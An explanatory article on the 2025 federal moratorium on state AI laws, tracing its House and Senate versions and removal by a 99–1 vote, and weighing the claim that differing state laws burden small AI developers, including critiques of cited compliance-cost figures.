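# The 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws and the small-developer argument

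## What would the moratorium have done, and how was it removed?

The moratorium on state AI laws was a provision of H.R. 1, the budget bill that Republicans in the US Congress wrote in 2025 and named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Supporters argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow down American AI companies, especially startups. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May. Senate Republicans rewrote it several times in June, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

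By spring 2025, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Its members had introduced scores of AI bills, but few had advanced. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide sympathetic to the idea, reports that more than 1,000 AI bills were introduced across the country in the first five months of the year, the great majority of them in state legislatures. Most bills die, so laws are the better measure, but counts of them differ. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found at least 200 laws the moratorium would have blocked, including rules for self-driving cars. The gap probably reflects how loosely people use the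 term "AI law", which was also a difficulty with the moratorium itself.

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal rule, but the moratorium contained no replacement. Frazier and Thierer cite a precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred discriminatory state taxes on online commerce and created no federal tax in their place. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees a sharper break with normal practice, because the ban covered state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

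The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill to avoid a filibuster. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome one, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill on spending, taxes or debt with a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, assesses the objection, and if it holds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state law looked vulnerable to such an objection. "That sounds to me like a policy change," said John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, in a report carried by MarketBeat.

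### The House text

Section 43201 would first have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) contained the moratorium. In the copy printed in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), for ten years from enactment no state or political subdivision "may enforce" any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

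The clause would have barred states only from enforcing AI laws. States could still have passed such laws, though they would have had little reason to. It applied regardless of company size, so it would have lifted state duties from the largest AI laboratories as well as from two-person startups.

The bill defined its terms broadly. It borrowed a 2020 federal definition of "artificial intelligence", which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. An "AI system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues "a simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This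 last definition did not require AI, so it would cover an old-fashioned regression formula that produces credit scores.

Four kinds of law could still have been enforced:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to clear legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax), unless federal law imposes the same requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on non-AI systems that do a comparable job;
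- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems;
- any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty, an exemption that House Republicans added shortly before the floor vote, as IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported.

Colorado's AI law, then due to take effect on 1 February 2026, shows how the ban would have worked. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and deployers (businesses that use such systems), to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The ban would have applied because the law regulates AI systems and does not qualify for an exception. Its purpose is not to speed up adoption, it does not impose the same duty on systems that do the same job without AI, and its penalties are civil. Colorado could have kept the statute on its books but could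 not have enforced it. According to Frazier and Thierer, general anti-discrimination law would have stayed in force and applied to a biased hiring tool as it does to a biased manager.

A state law that makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images of a real person would probably have survived because of the exception for criminal penalties. But that exception protected a provision only "to the extent that" breaking it is a crime, so any right the state also gave victims to sue would have been in danger. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, reviewed the state laws individually, and her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists such private suits among those the moratorium would have blocked. However, it says Washington's own law on fabricated intimate images might count as neutral about technology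 and therefore be exempt.

Lawyers disagreed most about laws that mention AI, or were plainly written with it in mind, but also cover other things. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice, real or simulated, against unauthorised commercial use. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in remarks carried by The Daily BS (2025) that the act was "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" as a law of general applicability. Cantwell thought the moratorium could block it. Frazier and Thierer expected broad privacy statutes such as California's to remain enforceable, apart from any AI-specific additions. Cantwell agreed about the statutes as a whole, but counted 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and expected the moratorium to block those provisions where they applied to AI.

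Some of this uncertainty came from the word "and," which joins the first three exceptions in the House text. Read literally, the text required a law to meet all three at once, so a neutral consumer-protection statute would qualify only if its main purpose were also to facilitate AI. Frazier and Thierer treat the exceptions as alternatives and argue that general laws were never the target. They add that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it made that clear, though judges dispute how far this presumption goes when a statute preempts expressly. The likely result was years of litigation over borderline cases.

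### The Senate versions and the broadband money

The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, largely on party lines. Cruz led work on the provision in the Senate, and his committee published its own version on 5 June. It replaced the direct ban with a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states about $42.45 billion to extend internet service. A state that wanted BEAD funds could not enforce its AI laws for ten years. The bill also added $500 million to the programme. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law-firm blog, attributed the redesign to the Byrd rule. The House's blanket preemption would probably have failed the rule's test, it explained, whereas a condition on federal funds at least concerns spending.

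The parliamentarian initially cleared the provision over the weekend of 21–22 June. By then the text used the term "temporary pause" instead of "moratorium", but the length was still ten years. Cruz published an updated version on 25 June, and a dispute began over how much money was at stake.

Cruz said the pause applied "if-and only if" a state chose to take a share of the new $500 million, so a state that declined would keep its broadband money and its AI laws. His office told Broadband Breakfast (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025) that the government had already legally committed all the older BEAD funds, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new money.

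Cantwell answered in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the funding condition would affect even states that took none of the new money. The condition covered amounts made available under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. It also applied when a state passed money on to "any other subgrantee", meaning the companies that build the networks, and no state had yet done so. Utah, for example, had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, even if Utah wanted none of the new money, it could not pay its broadband builders until it certified that it complied with the pause. The federal agency that runs BEAD could then cancel Utah's $317 million and either offer it again with the AI condition attached or send it to states that had complied.

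Outside lawyers leaned towards Cantwell's reading of the wording. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) judged that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also found a problem that neither senator had stressed. The pause was still phrased as a flat prohibition on states, and courts have let companies sue under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company might therefore have asked a federal judge to stop a state from enforcing its law, whatever the Commerce Department did about the money.

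On 26 June senators said that the parliamentarian had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite. The next day she approved the provision again, and Cruz said the issue was "settled". Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) quotes a statement from Senate Democrats that she had found the provision in order "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million".

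The question was not quite settled. The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, had made much the same case as Cantwell, but in an update it accepted that the redraft of 27 June fixed nearly every problem it had raised, leaving one ambiguous phrase. Arnold and Bullock thought on 30 June that both of their objections still applied. That day Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that a state could lose its existing BEAD funds only if it had taken some of the new money. Even by that account, a state that accepted a small new grant would have risked losing its entire allocation if it broke the conditions. Cantwell went further and argued that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could force the grant on states by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it.

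The parliamentarian's demand for a rewrite suggests that Cantwell had the better reading of the 25 June text. It is less clear whose reading was better for the version that followed. But Cruz's reading weakened his own argument. Spread evenly over fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, and a state that cared about its AI laws could easily have turned that down. Small developers, like everyone else, would then still have faced different laws in different states. The moratorium would have come close to the "single national standard for AI" that Lutnick had promised only under the broad reading, which put the full $42.45 billion at stake.

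### The Cruz–Blackburn deal and the vote

Republican senators Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee were among the firmest opponents, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Blackburn, whose state is home to the country music industry, announced on Friday 27 June that she would offer an amendment to strike the provision. By Sunday she had instead reached a deal with Cruz.

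The deal cut the pause from ten years to five. It also listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could keep enforcing, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or likeness. These laws could not, however, place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the list as a helpful clarification of what the text already allowed, but acknowledged that critics feared the burden condition. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it listed. Tennessee, for example, passed the ELVIS Act largely because AI had made voices easy to copy, so the act's burden falls mainly on AI, and a company could call that disproportionate.

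The deal lasted about a day. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking the states' laws (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cruz withdrew the compromise, blamed "outside interests" and said that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

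By then the Senate was voting on amendments through the night. It adopted Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 at midday, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The bill Trump signed on 4 July contained no limit on state AI laws.

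The 99–1 tally is a poor guide to how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz, who wrote the moratorium, voted to remove it. After he withdrew the compromise, only the ten-year version remained, he was urging colleagues to drop it, and a vote to keep it would have gained nothing. He remarked that many of them "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Tillis's lone vote to keep the moratorium doesn't show that he was its strongest supporter, since he opposed the whole budget bill and voted against it a few hours later. The vote does show that almost nobody would defend the ten-year version on the record after the deal had collapsed.

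The five-year version never came to a vote. Cruz said that it could have "passed easily" had Blackburn not backed out, which can't be verified, but the vote would probably have been close. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, Cruz could lose three Republicans and still keep it, because an amendment fails on a tie. The Texas Tribune had named four opponents. Blackburn's support would have reduced that to three, assuming nobody else changed sides. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and had fought the provision, said in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the episode a "near-enactment".

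## Why would differing state laws hurt small developers most?

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a startup pays nearly as much as a large company to comply with an AI law, so each new state law adds to the startup's disadvantage. Venture investors made this argument early and in the most detail, and trade associations for businesses of every size then adopted it.

### Who made the argument

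Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in startups, which it calls "Little Tech". It profits when they grow, so it has a direct interest in keeping their costs down. Writing for the firm three months before the House vote, Perault (2025) warned in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that patchworks of state laws could "cripple Little Tech", and raised the idea of a moratorium. The firm's political allies also include the president of a large AI company, OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Together they back a network of campaign groups that planned to oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on advanced AI models.

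The American Innovators Network (AIN) calls itself "the national voice for Little Tech". Its *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* lists the network's partners as Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and four technology companies: Anyscale, Exowatt, Scale AI and Sourcegraph. The list gives a fair idea of whose interests the network represents, but it doesn't show whether each partner funds the network, or by how much.

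Two other groups spoke for startups. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) represents investors. Its letter to the Senate majority leader, NVCA (2025), described contradictory state laws as an "existential" risk to early-stage companies. Engine, a non-profit advocacy group, says it works with a community of thousands of startups.

Broader business groups made the same point about small firms in general. The US Chamber of Commerce and local chambers predicted that a patchwork of state laws would "hit the hardest on small businesses" in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Seven small-business associations, including the US Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association, signed a joint letter (U.S. Black Chambers, 2025). Most of the letter's examples are firms that use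 AI for bookkeeping, stock control or customer service. Such firms are deployers of AI, and some state laws treat deployers quite differently from developers.

Most of these groups would gain from lighter regulation, but their opponents accepted part of the argument. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) called the moratorium far too broad but agreed that preemption would spare startups high compliance costs. Supporters had other reasons too, mainly that slower American development would help China.

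### How the argument works

The argument begins with fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with the size of the firm. Someone has to read a new law, decide whether it applies, write the documents it requires and perhaps change the product. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, as Perault points out, and can assign a few lawyers and engineers to the task. A startup may have no full-time lawyer, and any engineer it moves to compliance stops working on the product.

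Differing laws increase these costs. If two states define a "high-risk" system differently, a developer has to check its product against both definitions. The second state's law usually adds a smaller cost than the first, because the firm can reuse some of its work.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a later essay for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that small AI developers often can't avoid a state's law by leaving the state. It contrasts them with the pork producers in a 2023 Supreme Court case about a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The court upheld the law partly because producers could meet California's standard everywhere, run a separate operation for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass on some of the cost to customers.

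According to this argument, an AI developer has fewer options. It cannot control where other people run a model it has published openly, and it cannot assess a model's safety for one state alone. It also cannot easily raise prices, because the leading models have free versions and a large rival can cover its legal bills from other income.

This argument is convincing for open models. It is weaker for a startup that sells hiring software under contract, because the startup knows who its customers are and can turn down those in Colorado. Losing their business could still hurt a young company with few customers.

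Suppose that one state's AI law costs a company $40,000 a year to obey, and that four more states pass differing laws that add $10,000 each. The total of $80,000 is 4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $2 million, and 0.004% for one that brings in $2 billion.

| Policy | Cost to the $2 million firm | Cost to the $2 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
| Five differing state laws | $80,000 (4% of revenue) | $80,000 (0.004%) |
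| One federal rule equal to the first state's law | $40,000 (2%) | $40,000 (0.002%) |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | $0 | $0 |
| Five differing state laws with a size threshold between the two firms | $0 | $80,000 (0.004%) |

The example exaggerates the gap, because a large company usually has more products to check and so pays more in total. But it separates two costs that the word "patchwork" conflates. Only half of the small firm's $80,000 comes from differences between states. The other half is the cost of complying with any rule at all, and it would remain under a single federal rule. As a share of revenue, that cost would still be a thousand times as high for the small firm as for the large one.

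So the patchwork argument supports removing the differences between laws. To justify removing all the rules, supporters needed a further argument, for example that the rules do too little good to be worth even $40,000. Perault and Ramaswamy were among those who offered one, contending that the safety protocols, assessments and audits in bills such as New York's would burden developers without making anyone safer. That may be true of particular bills, but it would be just as true if only one state had passed them, or if Congress had. The NVCA came closer to supporting a single rule, since it wanted the moratorium "paired with" federal standards, but the moratorium contained none.

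In the last row of the table, a size threshold saves the small firm the same amount as the moratorium does, but the large firm still has to obey the rules. The scope of the small-developer argument therefore depends on which state laws have thresholds.

### Laws on frontier models

The best-known state laws on "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, do have them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers determine at the outset that a model was safe and held them liable for that judgement, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, about three months after the Senate removed the moratorium. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

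SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, counting its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

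New York eventually adopted the same thresholds as California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was debating the moratorium. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. A 2026 amendment replaced this test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), the civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

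The $2 million firm in the example would therefore have no duties under either law unless it had raised enough from investors to train a model at frontier scale. Even then, its duties would be light. It would have to publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

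Supporters can reply that companies may cross a threshold and legislators may lower it. SB 53 gives some grounds for this concern, because from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and recommend any changes. The legislature also declared in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But the department can only recommend changes, and the act directs it to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced" developers. A company that crosses the revenue threshold has more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for compliance. If computing becomes cheaper, smaller firms may well cross the 10^26-operation threshold, but they would have only the lighter duties.

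Engine replies differently, arguing that startups build their products on the large models and would suffer if a developer that feared liability withheld a model or restricted what customers could do with it. This worry was reasonable for SB 1047 and for the original RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban, and Engine expected SB 53 to add less cost and uncertainty than SB 1047 would have. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) still maintains that frontier laws affect startups, but it gives no example of a startup that has lost access to a model because of them.

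The frontier laws have also grown more alike. Illinois passed one in 2026 that follows the California and New York requirements and adds mandatory outside audits starting in 2028. Some differences remain, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, but they matter mainly to a few companies.

### Laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses

The small-developer argument is much stronger against laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or therapy. These laws generally apply based on what a product does, so they can cover a three-person company that builds a hiring tool or a chatbot on somebody else's model.

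Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems had a narrow exemption based on size, but it covered only deployers and so did not help small developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from running a risk-management programme, completing yearly impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. To qualify, a deployer could not train the system on its own data, had to use it as the developer intended, and had to give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. Exempt deployers still had to take reasonable care against discrimination, notify people before the system helped to decide their case, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal.

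Colorado's law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court with the Justice Department's support. According to the *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), the court ordered the state's attorney general on 27 April 2026 not to enforce the law, or any amendment of it, until the attorney general had written rules and the court had ruled on the case. Governor Jared Polis, who had supported the federal moratorium, signed a replacement on 14 May.

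The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments for everyone. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people they use such a system, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Both must keep records for three years. In most cases a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, though this protection expires in 2030.

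The National Law Review notes that the new law has no small-business exemption. The old exemption excused small deployers from duties that the new law no longer places on anyone, so losing it has a limited effect. But the remaining duties apply equally to a five-person startup and a multinational, so the fixed-cost argument holds for those duties.

Chatbot laws show how differences between states add to the burden. State legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, by Engine's count, and at least a dozen became law. Nevada and Illinois, for example, generally forbid using AI to provide mental healthcare, apart from tasks such as scheduling. Utah allows it and gives providers a legal defence if they test and supervise their systems. A startup could not offer the same therapy chatbot in all three states, however much paperwork it completed. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law also lets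 individuals sue, which adds a further risk.

A moratorium would not have removed every such burden. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a felony in 2026 to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. The House version of the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, so that felony might have survived. The moratorium would probably also have left in force most of the privacy laws that apply to startups. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* reports that at a June 2026 founders' roundtable sponsored by AIN, Josh Schwartz of the startup Phaselaw said it was "nearly impossible" to comply with every applicable privacy law.

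Supporters are right that duties can also reach small companies through contracts, even if a law has a size threshold. Haykel summarises an Illinois law that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell employees when they use it in employment decisions. An employer that buys its software from a startup will probably want test results, a promise that the product complies and compensation if it doesn't, and a small supplier is in a poor position to refuse. Colorado's replacement law limits this practice by voiding contract terms that make one company cover liability for another's discrimination, but customers can still demand documents and assurances.

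State politicians have taken the small-firm argument seriously. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in 2025 because of its "especially onerous burden on smaller firms", and Texas cut its own bill back heavily before passing it. But Engine found that legislators turned from broad laws to narrower rules on specific products and industries, so a startup may now have lighter duties in total but more laws to track.

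### Why did large companies back the moratorium?

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the "top priority" for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Yet if differing state laws protect these companies from startups, they had a reason to leave those laws in place.

Supporters can explain this without giving up their argument, because a company may want lower costs for itself even if its smaller rivals would benefit more. Perault acknowledged that large platforms also find a patchwork "inconvenient, complicated, and costly". In the worked example, a moratorium saves the large firm $80,000, the same amount it saves the small one. A large company might accept slightly stronger competition from startups in return for fewer rules and lawsuits.

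A less charitable explanation for the small-developer argument is that large companies had the most to gain from a moratorium, but startups made more sympathetic beneficiaries. Actual laws do not cost every firm the same $80,000. The frontier laws place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a moratorium would have relieved those companies and done little for small ones. In June 2025 these duties were still mostly prospective, since SB 53 had not passed and the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. But that version of the RAISE Act was harsher than the one New York eventually adopted, so large developers had good reason to want it blocked.

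Both explanations are plausible, and the lobbying alone can't show which mattered more. The effect on competition is easier to judge, and it depends on the kind of law. Blocking a chatbot or hiring law with no size threshold would help a startup more than a large company, relative to revenue. Blocking a frontier law would help the large company more, because the startup was already exempt. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds.

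OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that a large developer can accept state regulation when the states agree with one another. OpenAI had opposed similar bills, but in 2026 it endorsed the Illinois frontier law as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Some founders suspect large developers of worse motives. At the roundtable that Axios reported, Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the startup Creed, complained of attempts to use regulation to make it harder for new companies to enter the market. That may describe some lobbying over the details of new rules, but it does not explain what large companies did in the summer of 2025, when they were trying to stop states from enforcing most AI rules at all.

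## What do the cost figures show?

The costs in the worked example above were invented. Supporters of federal preemption have cited specific figures for what state AI laws cost small firms and the wider economy, mostly since the Senate vote. Their sources include a company's spending abroad, a study of EU law, a California privacy regulation and economic models that assume the size of the harm. None of them isolates the cost of differences between state AI laws, though some help show what regulation costs a small firm.

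### PerceptIn's compliance bill

In January 2026 Fortune published a commentary, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, by James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons. It opens with PerceptIn, a startup that ran small self-driving vehicles. According to the commentary, PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations but paid more than $344,000 per deployment, and it had gone out of business two months earlier.

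These amounts match those given by Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*. Weiyue Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Shaoshan Liu its chief executive, so they knew the company's accounts but were not neutral observers. They describe three cases, all outside the United States:

- In China, which had no rules for such vehicles at the time, PerceptIn had to design its own tests. It spent $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, on a site for testing and demonstrations.
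- In a European city, PerceptIn had to prepare a plan for handling 40 risky scenarios. It had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but the process took 400 days and $200,000.
- In Japan, it spent $500,000 over more than two years on preparation and marketing to win the government's confidence.

Wu and Liu put the average compliance cost of a deployment at $344,000, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. They don't show how they calculated the $344,000, but the three cases average $333,000. The $10,000 was the budget for the European project alone, but the commentary compares it with an average across several projects.

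PerceptIn was paying for permission to run driverless vehicles, which is very different from complying with a state law on chatbots or hiring software. In China, much of the expense arose because there were no rules to follow. Wu and Liu blame "the lack of a standardized AI regulatory framework" and propose an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Their experience supports having a common standard, which the moratorium did not provide.

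The commentary also credits "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" with finding that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs lowers a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. The same calculation appears in Wu and Liu's paper. Liu has a master's degree from Harvard, which may explain the description.

The result comes from a simulation with assumed numbers. Wu and Liu raise the fixed compliance cost of a startup with $2 million in revenue from $200,000 to $600,000. The extra $400,000 is 20% of revenue, so the startup's margin falls by 20 percentage points. Their "tech giant", which has only $20 million in revenue, faces the same increase, and its margin falls from 22% to 20%. The simulation correctly illustrates the fixed-cost argument, but the startup makes a loss only because Wu and Liu assume that its fixed compliance costs start at a tenth of its revenue and then triple.

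### The 17% overhead

Fortune's commentary cites "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The number almost certainly comes from a study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies did for the European Commission on the EU's proposed AI Act. According to Wu and Liu's summary of that study, compliance would cost €29,277 a year for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop.

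The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had misused the figure in 2021. It applied the 17% to all spending on AI and concluded that the act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. Even for those systems, only a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements would pay the full 17%. If high-risk systems cost about as much as other systems, the average across all AI spending would be less than 2%.

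The study's estimate for quality management systems is more worrying for small firms. A company selling a high-risk system would need one, which is a set of documented procedures for building and checking its products. CEPS estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. That would be a heavy fixed cost for a startup with revenue of a few million euros.

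But all these estimates are for a single EU-wide law, so they show what a startup might pay under one common standard, not how much differing laws would add to that cost.

### California's $16,000 a year

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimated the cost of new Californian rules at "nearly $16,000" a year for a small business. Their figure covers rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity. Fortune's commentary gives the same amount but attributes it to privacy and cybersecurity rules alone.

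Neither article shows how anyone calculated the number. The closest official figure is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* of August 2025. It estimates that a small business would pay between $6,058 and $38,225 at first, and then $16,377 a year for ten years. In January, Crenshaw (2026) gave a less precise figure, "exceeding $10,000".

Many covered firms would probably pay less than $16,377. The agency's statement puts the total cost at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses of all sizes, which averages about $9,200 per business per year. $16,377 may be the cost for a small firm that has to follow most of the rules.

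Only part of the cost comes from anything like AI regulation. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, divided up the first-year cost of an earlier and broader draft for the agency:

| Part of the 2024 draft | Estimated first-year cost, all businesses |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
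| Privacy risk assessments | $207 million |

For the rules on automated decisions, the economists assumed that each affected business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They based the hours largely on their own judgement, and they didn't know whether the rules would affect 13,000 businesses or 52,000.

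The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the draft. According to its final statement of reasons, the rules on automated decisions now cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The agency also removed language about AI and generative models from the rules on when a business must assess privacy risks. In a comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited the agency's revised cost estimates as $1.2 billion in total and $143 million for automated decisions, and called the second estimate much too low.

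By the agency's estimates, the rules closest to AI regulation made up about 12% of the cost. If a small firm's costs divide the same way, these rules account for roughly $2,000 of the $16,377. The share could well be higher for small firms, because many will not need the expensive cybersecurity audit. A firm with revenue of $25 million or less needs an audit only if more than half of that revenue comes from selling or sharing personal information, according to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*.

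Most small businesses fall outside the rules altogether. Behnke and colleagues used a state definition under which a small business has fewer than 100 employees and annual revenue below $15 million. The California Department of Finance (2024) lists three ways for a business to come under the rules:

- it has annual revenue above about $28 million;
- it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information;
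- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.

A small business can't meet the revenue test, so only those that trade heavily in personal information are covered. The agency estimated their number at between 6,915 and 27,659. Crenshaw and Richards nonetheless extend the cost to 29.2 million small businesses outside California, and warn that it will make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. Few coffee shops trade in the data of 100,000 people, but an advertising startup easily might, and the cost is a real concern for that kind of company.

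The Californian assessment is also somewhat relevant to the patchwork argument. Behnke and colleagues expected firms already following Colorado's AI law to spend less on California's rules, because some duties overlap. They also expected the continuing cost of California's rules to fall as more states passed similar laws. They couldn't say how large these savings would be.

Business groups dispute the official estimates. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports a study that found the agency had understated the costs and overstated the savings. There is reason to doubt the savings. The Department of Finance accepted most of the method but asked why investment across the state would first fall by 5.5% and then be nearly 36% higher by 2036.

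### Job losses in Colorado and nationwide

The most alarming figures come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, which estimated that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce the state's employment by roughly 40,000 jobs and its output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. It used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies that estimates how a change in one industry affects hiring, prices and sales in others.

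This result came from assuming a 1% rise in production costs in six industries: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. The institute chose the 1% figure partly because data were scarce, and called it "highly conservative". It did not derive the figure from the law's requirements.
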